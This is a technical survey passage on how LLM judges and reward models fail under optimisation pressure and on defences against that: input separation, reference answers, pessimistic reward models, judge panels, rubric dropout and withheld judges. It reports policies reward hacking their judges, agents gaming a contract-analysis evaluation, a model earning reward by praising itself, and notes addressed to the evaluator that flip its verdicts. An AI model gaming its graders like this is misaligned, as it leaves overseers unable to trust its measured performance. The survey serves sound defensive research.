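Length, tone, claims of authority and text addressed to the judge can all sway a verdict, though the strongest newer models now largely resist text addressed to them. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) took pairs of answers and added a note addressed to the evaluator to the worse one. The note reversed only 0.4–2.3% of correct verdicts by GPT-5.6, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, but 77% of those by Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model. Among 14 inexpensive "decision models", which return probabilities without writing any text, it reversed between zero and 49%. This variation matters because a judge used in training may have to score thousands of answers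 per batch, which gives developers a reason to use a cheap one.

The strongest judges also changed most of their verdicts when the better answer was rewritten in an angry, fearful or sad tone, even though two models found that nearly all the rewrites kept the original content.

### What fixed examples leave out

RobustJudge and Subramanian's study both tested judges on fixed sets of answers. Some RobustJudge attacks searched for high-scoring text, but none adapted to a known defence, as a policy in training would.

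Even without training, a judge can fail when the kind of answers it scores changes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels of chatbot responses to attacks. Such judges usually agree well with people on standard test sets, but here they did only slightly better than chance on average. The sample was unusually hard because people labeled only responses that another automatic judge had flagged as harmful. The study also found that attacks which generate many responses and keep the one a judge rates most harmful can look more successful than they are, because they select for the judge's mistakes. Optimizing a policy for high scores has a similar effect.

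*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) used LLM judges to watch for cheating while a policy trained. With idealised monitors, higher accuracy led to better policies. Real LLM judges did worse than that trend predicted, and simple features of the policy's responses misled them. This is probably because a real judge's errors follow patterns that a policy can learn. If so, two judges with the same accuracy on a fixed test can differ greatly in safety.

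Developers can also plant a task that nobody can pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an accidental task of this kind that exposed agents gaming their evaluation. The agents had scored 100% on a set of contract-analysis tasks, but the same system scored 68% in an environment where it couldn't cheat.

### Separating instructions from the answer

An LLM judge receives its instructions and the answer as one stream of text, so it may treat a sentence in the answer as an instruction. Input separation puts the developer's instructions in one marked section and the answer in another. It also removes any reserved markers from the answer, so that a policy can't imitate the boundary.

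RobustJudge tested an adaptation of StruQ that changes only the input format. The adaptation reduced successful attacks by an average of 6.5 percentage points, with large differences between translation directions. A judge trained to respect the boundary between its instructions and the text it judges might do better. The test used fixed examples, so it doesn't show whether a policy would find a way around that boundary.

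Separation also protects the judge only against instructions placed in the answer. The judge still has to read the answer to assess it, and a fluent solution with a wrong sum can mislead it without containing any instructions. Separation would probably not have prevented most of the gaming in Wang's experiment.

### Comparing with a reference answer

A judge given a reference answer only has to decide whether a solution's final result matches it, rather than whether the solution looks right. Subramanian had GPT-5.6 write one short reference per prompt, then asked the decision models whether each response agreed with it. Eleven of the 14 models reached 90–93% accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of identifying correct answers, about the same as GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

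References also removed much of the advantage of elaborate answers. Without a reference, a decision model called Jev was 12.9 points less accurate when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. Adding a reference reduced this gap to 0.1 points. The method is cheap because every answer to a prompt can share one reference. Judging 16 answers with Jev cost about half a cent in total, compared with eight cents for GPT-5.6 with reasoning.

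But a reference can mislead the judge when a question has several good answers. On RewardBench 2, which covers a wider range of tasks, references lowered the accuracy of several of the strongest decision models. Jev's fell from 82% to 75%. If the reference is wrong, the judge will reward every answer that repeats the mistake.

Subramanian used only fixed examples, but Lyu and colleagues tested reference-based judges, which can see the correct answer, while a policy trained against them. The policy still learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems that began with planted patterns. The judges sometimes accepted text that contained no answer.

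The exception was xVerify, a model built to check answers. It accepted each planted pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policy never exploited it in six runs. It was the smallest of the seven judges, with half a billion parameters, so a small judge built for a narrow task can be safer than a large general one. But the runs lasted only 300 steps, and the researchers looked only for the 14 known patterns.

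### Training on known failures

A developer can collect answers that have fooled a judge, label them as wrong and train the judge on them. Al Masoud and colleagues describe Master-RM, a judge trained this way that had a false-positive rate close to zero. That result comes from a fixed set of examples of failures that people already knew about.

In four extra runs, Lyu and colleagues tested a nearly perfect repair of one failure by using a rule to reject every answer that followed a chosen pattern. In two of the runs, they blocked the pattern that had fooled the judge most often, but this changed nothing because the policy had been exploiting a different pattern. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited before, and it switched to another. This delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

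Training a judge may work better than a rule if the judge also learns to reject similar failures. But a developer can't assume it will. Qwen3.6-35B, a judge released in 2026, accepted one of the 14 patterns on 85% of problems and each of the others on at most about 3%, so a developer who tested only the other 13 would have considered it safe.

Repairs will probably help most if developers make them in order of exposure, then measure exposure again with the current policy. Exposure predicts only the first pattern a policy exploits. In several runs, the policy later switched to another pattern that fooled the judge more often.

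### Scoring low where evidence is thin

The defences so far apply to LLM judges that read instructions. Reward models tend to misjudge answers unlike their training data, and they score some of them far too high. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps a policy away from such answers, but it also discourages good answers that are unusual.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, lower the doubtful scores instead. They look for the reward model r that solves

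min over r, max over π, of V(r, π) − V(r, π_ref) + β × L(r)

V(r, π) is the average score that r gives to the answers of a policy π, and π_ref is a fixed reference policy. L(r) measures how badly r predicts the preference labels, and β sets the weight on L(r). The inner step finds the policy whose average score under r exceeds the reference policy's by the most. The outer step changes r to shrink that gap while keeping L(r) low.

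Suppose two reward models predict the labels equally well, and both give ordinary answers a score of 2. For a rare kind of answer that no labeler has seen, the first model gives a score of 5 and the second gives 1. A policy could gain three points under the first model by producing the rare answers, but would gain nothing under the second, so the objective favours the second. If labels showed that people prefer the rare answers, the second model would predict those labels badly and lose its advantage.

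In practice, the method starts with an ordinary reward model. It samples up to 64 answers per prompt, takes the one with the highest score, and adjusts the model to reduce that answer's lead over the reference policy's answer without losing accuracy on the labels. It repeats this many times. Xu and colleagues then trained a new policy against the finished reward model, so this was a test under real optimisation pressure. The policy summarised online posts, and a larger LLM compared its summaries with human ones:

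| Reward model | Win rate with a drift penalty | Win rate without one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the penalty, training against the ordinary reward model ruined the policy, which had won 25.6% of comparisons beforehand, but training against the pessimistic model did not. The pessimistic model's best result was barely higher than the ordinary model's, so its benefit on this task was mostly safety rather than quality. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, the pessimistic method reached 98.3% positive sentiment, compared with 91.8% for ordinary training with a penalty.

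The policies were small, with 1 billion parameters in the summary experiment, and another LLM judged which summaries were better. Any bias that LLM shared with the reward model would not show up in the win rates. Xu and colleagues also prove that the policy found by picking the best of several answers does nearly as well as any comparable policy, but only if the preference data cover that policy and the model can represent the true reward.

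### Discounting updates that could easily reverse

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the reward model unchanged and modify how the policy learns from it. In their training method, an answer's advantage is its score minus the average score for its group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, so an error in the sign pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

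Their method estimates how easily each sign could flip. The last step of a typical reward model multiplies a list of features h by a list of weights w. The advantage A is then w multiplied by the difference between the answer's features and the group's average features, h̄. Changing the weights by a total distance of ε can change A by at most ε × ‖h − h̄‖, so the smallest change that could flip the sign is

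Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, so a modest advantage shrinks more, and can even reverse, when the answer is unusual for its group. Suppose ε is 0.1 and two answers each have an advantage of 0.6. If the first is 2 units from the group's average features, Δ is 0.3 and the answer keeps two-thirds of its advantage. If the second is 12 units away, Δ is 0.05 and the multiplier is −1, so training discourages an answer it would otherwise have encouraged.

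Ono and colleagues tested the adjustment during policy training, using a larger model as a proxy for people's true preferences. Summaries by a 1-billion-parameter policy had a 60% win rate against human-written ones with the adjustment and 21% without it. On general instructions, ordinary training lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 38% to 27%, while adjusted training raised it to 49%. The adjustment added negligible computing time.

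For one of the four policies that wrote summaries, the method did no better than ordinary training, and a rival method did much better than both. The method's gains shrank as the reward model got more preference data. Quality collapsed despite the adjustment when the drift penalty was very weak, so developers still need that penalty. The researchers chose the settings for every method by checking the stand-in for true preferences, which a developer would not have.

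Both methods depend on signs that the reward model is unsure, and a coalition's labels can remove those signs. Suppose the coalition supplies most of the labels on one company's products. A pessimistic reward model has to fit those labels to keep its loss low, so it will still give high scores to praise for the company. If the model has learned that preference firmly, a flattering answer's advantage will be hard to flip from positive to negative, so training will reinforce that answer at nearly full strength.

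## Panels of LLM judges and their shared errors

A policy that has found one judge's weakness gains less from it if other judges also score the answer. Suppose a certain kind of flawed answer fools each of three judges 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, it fools at least two of them about 10% of the time. With nine judges, it fools a majority only about 2% of the time. But if the same answers fool all nine, the panel is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single judge.

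### Counting independent votes

A standard formula from survey statistics measures how much of a panel's size is real. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of r, then

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A correlation of 0 means that one judge's mistakes are unrelated to another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err together. For eight judges:

| Average correlation r | Calculation | Effective votes |
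|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 / 1 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 8 / 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.7 | 8 / 5.9 | 1.4 |

Averaging cancels errors that differ between judges but leaves the ones they share. If r is the correlation between judges' errors, the number of effective votes can't exceed 1/r, however many judges a developer adds. At r = 0.7 the limit is 1.43, and eight judges provide 1.36.

The formula uses the average correlation between pairs of judges, r, which can hide a group of judges that make the same errors. Suppose five of nine judges are copies of one model and the other four are independent. Ten of the 36 pairs are then perfectly correlated, so r is 0.28 and the panel has 2.8 effective votes. But the five copies win every majority vote, so a policy has to fool only one model. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, created a similar problem by planting errors that affected a subgroup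 of judges. The measured correlation fell and the formula's result rose from 3.4 effective votes to 6.0, although the majority had become less reliable.

### Eight AI reviewers on the same papers

In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei and colleagues (2026) had up to eight LLMs from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences from 2021 to 2025. They compared the results with human judgments recorded at four stages: the independent reviews, the authors' rebuttal, the reviewers' discussion and the area chair's decision.

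Individually, the models did well. Their scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as closely as other humans' scores did, and Kimi K3 did best. But all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'. Their combined reviews still missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. (The figure of 2.4 to 3.0 is a number of people, whose errors are also somewhat correlated, so it isn't the same as effective votes.)

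Letting the models respond to one another didn't remove their shared errors. Their scores moved together through the rebuttal, the discussion and the final decision. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), nine models also acted as area chair. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read human reviews.

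Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, highlighting missed weaknesses in the prompts, and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

All of this measures agreement with people, who are an imperfect standard. Two NeurIPS committees disagreed about many of the same papers, and the main measure of missed weaknesses gave the models no credit for problems that only the models noticed. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, rated AI reviews above those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. A panel of excellent reviewers can therefore still add little to the best of them.

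The study also did not test resistance to attack. A panel that agrees with people about ordinary papers might still fail as a group on a paper written to get high scores. The position paper *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* gives some reason for concern, since having a language model rewrite a paper could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers.

Panels look better when an error counts as caught if any judge finds it. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. All seven errors they missed were cases where Litvak had deleted information. But Litvak didn't count false alarms, and a training reward that penalized every answer that any judge objected to might penalize many good ones.

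### Errors across model families

Using judges from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they chose wrong answers at random on four-option questions, they would match only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

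In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine LLM judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, using items each labeled by 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected of independent judges.

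Hossain and colleagues compared several panels on 400 pairs of chatbot answers:

| Panel | Average correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The strongest models made few mistakes but tended to make them on the same examples. Mixing strong and weak models gave the highest number of effective votes, because the two groups' errors were almost unrelated, but a panel of three strong models was slightly more accurate. On a safety dataset where the strong models made more mistakes, the mixed panel was the most accurate. A developer therefore can't choose a panel by effective votes alone.

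Some of the correlation may only mean that some questions are hard for every model. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, found that the median chance-corrected agreement between models fell from 0.50 to about zero after adjusting for question difficulty. Kohli's adjustment for difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, whereas Zinner used a type of statistical model that infers it from the AI models' own answers, so a question that misleads all of them for a shared reason counts as difficult. Whether shared errors come from difficulty or another cause matters less for gaming, because a policy can exploit an answer that every judge misreads in either case.

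Ambiguous labels can also make errors look shared. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested three LLM judges on 84 cases that a decision model had confidently gotten wrong. The judges repeated the model's error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with about 121 expected. But human raters had disagreed on most of these cases, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable opinions.

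### Reward-model ensembles in training

A reward-model ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, most simply by averaging them. More cautious rules take the lowest score or subtract a penalty when the models disagree, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes. Ensembles reduce gaming but do not eliminate it, because all the models may make similar mistakes on answers unlike their training data.

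Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement is an unreliable warning. Write each model's error as c + u, where c is the same for every model and u is separate and independent. With J models,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

Adding models shrinks only the part that comes from u, and disagreement between models doesn't depend on c. Suppose five models all give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all five models overrate it. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

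Afrin and Shihab also had five models pick the best of up to 32 answers to school mathematics problems. The ensemble picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the models did individually, on average, and it overrated its choices less. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the models' scores clearly beat a plain average. Even with 32 answers, the ensemble picked a correct one for only about a tenth of the problems, although more than a third of the problems had a correct answer among the 32.

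Training a policy puts more pressure on the judges. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average verdict of four models from different families, one of them the policy's own base model. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, and the policy's math accuracy improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a result that fits this pattern. If the models' errors average out to zero, the policy approaches the best possible one as the number of models n grows, with a shortfall proportional to 1/√n, but if the models share a bias, it approaches the best policy according to their biased average.

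Keeping only the preference labels that most judges agree on has the same weakness. Hossain and colleagues found that shared errors could pass this filter. When they planted errors in at least 20% of the data, a policy trained on the filtered labels preferred the better answers less strongly, though the effect on its accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Drawing the judge or rubric at random

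A developer could instead draw one judge at random for each prompt. Suppose one of four judges accepts a flawed pattern 80% of the time and the others never do. The pattern then earns an average reward of 0.2, instead of the 0.8 it would earn from the first judge alone. Averaging all four judges' scores gives the same 0.2 with less noise, but takes four times as many judge calls. A majority vote would never reward the pattern. If all four judges accept it 80% of the time, it earns an average of 0.8 whichever judge is drawn.

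Assigning judges to items at random helps against human colluders, who can help an accomplice only with the items they happen to receive. It works less well against a policy that exploits a flaw common to every judge, because the exploit works whichever judge is scoring.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) randomly removed some of a rubric's criteria for each prompt at every training step and scored all 16 answers to that prompt on the rest. The answers had to be scored on the same criteria because training compares them with one another. For the same reason, a developer who rotated judges would have to use the same judge for every answer to a prompt.

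GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which played no part in training, scored the results. On science questions, dropping about half of the rubric's criteria raised the average score Claude gave an 8-billion-parameter policy late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. The gain on medical questions was only two points. Dropping 30–50% of the criteria worked best, and dropping 60% did slightly worse than using the full rubric.

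Gaming continued even with dropout. On the science questions, Claude's score fell 16 points from its peak when half the criteria were dropped and 22 points with the full rubric. The peaks were similar, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would have gained little from dropout.

Related criteria also need to be removed together. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, deciding separately for each removes both only 25% of the time, while making one random decision for the pair removes both 50% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues got better results when they removed related criteria jointly. For the same reason, a developer who rotates judges should rotate out closely related ones together, or the policy can keep exploiting a weakness they share.

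### Judges kept out of training

Withholding one judge from a large panel for later checks only slightly reduces the panel's effective votes. With r = 0.3, going from eight judges to seven reduces them from 2.6 to 2.5.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies against one judge and had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the answers. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of these criteria that all three other judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

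The withheld judges detected gaming that the training score did not show. The weak training judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions, so a withheld judge may also miss some of the gaming. A fault in the rubric can affect the withheld judge too. Even with the stronger training judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges assessing the answers without it preferred the original model. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise.

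Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood closely followed the withheld judges' scores in all four runs and peaked within 100 steps of when those scores peaked.

A judge withheld from training loses some of its value each time a developer uses it to choose between versions of a policy, because the version with the highest score may be the one the judge overrates most. This puts much weaker optimization pressure on the judge than training on its scores, but a developer who makes many such choices would be wise to keep another judge for the final check.

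### What people and rule-based checks add

One person whose errors are unrelated to the models' can improve a panel of LLM judges more than many extra models can. Suppose a panel has eight LLM judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.7, and each is as accurate as the person. Doubling the panel to 16 models raises the effective number of independent votes from 1.36 to 1.39. Adding the person instead raises it to 2.36, if the person's verdict gets about 42% of the weight. If all nine votes counted equally, it would be only 1.7.

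Having people judge every answer costs too much, so the choice of which answers they see matters. If they see only those on which the models disagree, they will miss errors that every model shares. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary conference where three AI reviewers together shortlist 200 of 1,000 papers and experts accept 120 of those. If the reviewers tend to overlook the same papers, the overlap between their shortlists implies that at least 150 acceptable papers are among the 800 that none of them chose. Experts could estimate the share of acceptable papers among the 800 to within about five percentage points by reading a random 192 of them. A developer could likewise have people judge a random sample of the answers on which the whole panel agrees.

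People can share biases with the models, especially models trained on human preferences, and labelers can collude. But even inaccurate checks can help if their errors are random. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, simulated monitors with 70% accuracy suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate.

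A program that checks part of an answer doesn't score style or tone, so a policy can't exploit preferences about them. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes training a model to predict how a computer environment will respond to an agent. An LLM judge scored the predictions, and the model learned to earn rewards by praising itself. The developers made part of the reward depend on a rule-based test of correctness, which the judge's biases couldn't affect. Suppose the rule supplies 30% of the reward and the judge 70%. A wrong answer that gets full marks from the judge earns 0.7, while a correct one that the judge scores at 0.6 earns 0.72. If the judge scored the correct answer at 0.5, it would earn only 0.65, less than the wrong one. A small rule-based share may therefore not be enough when the judge strongly prefers the wrong answer.
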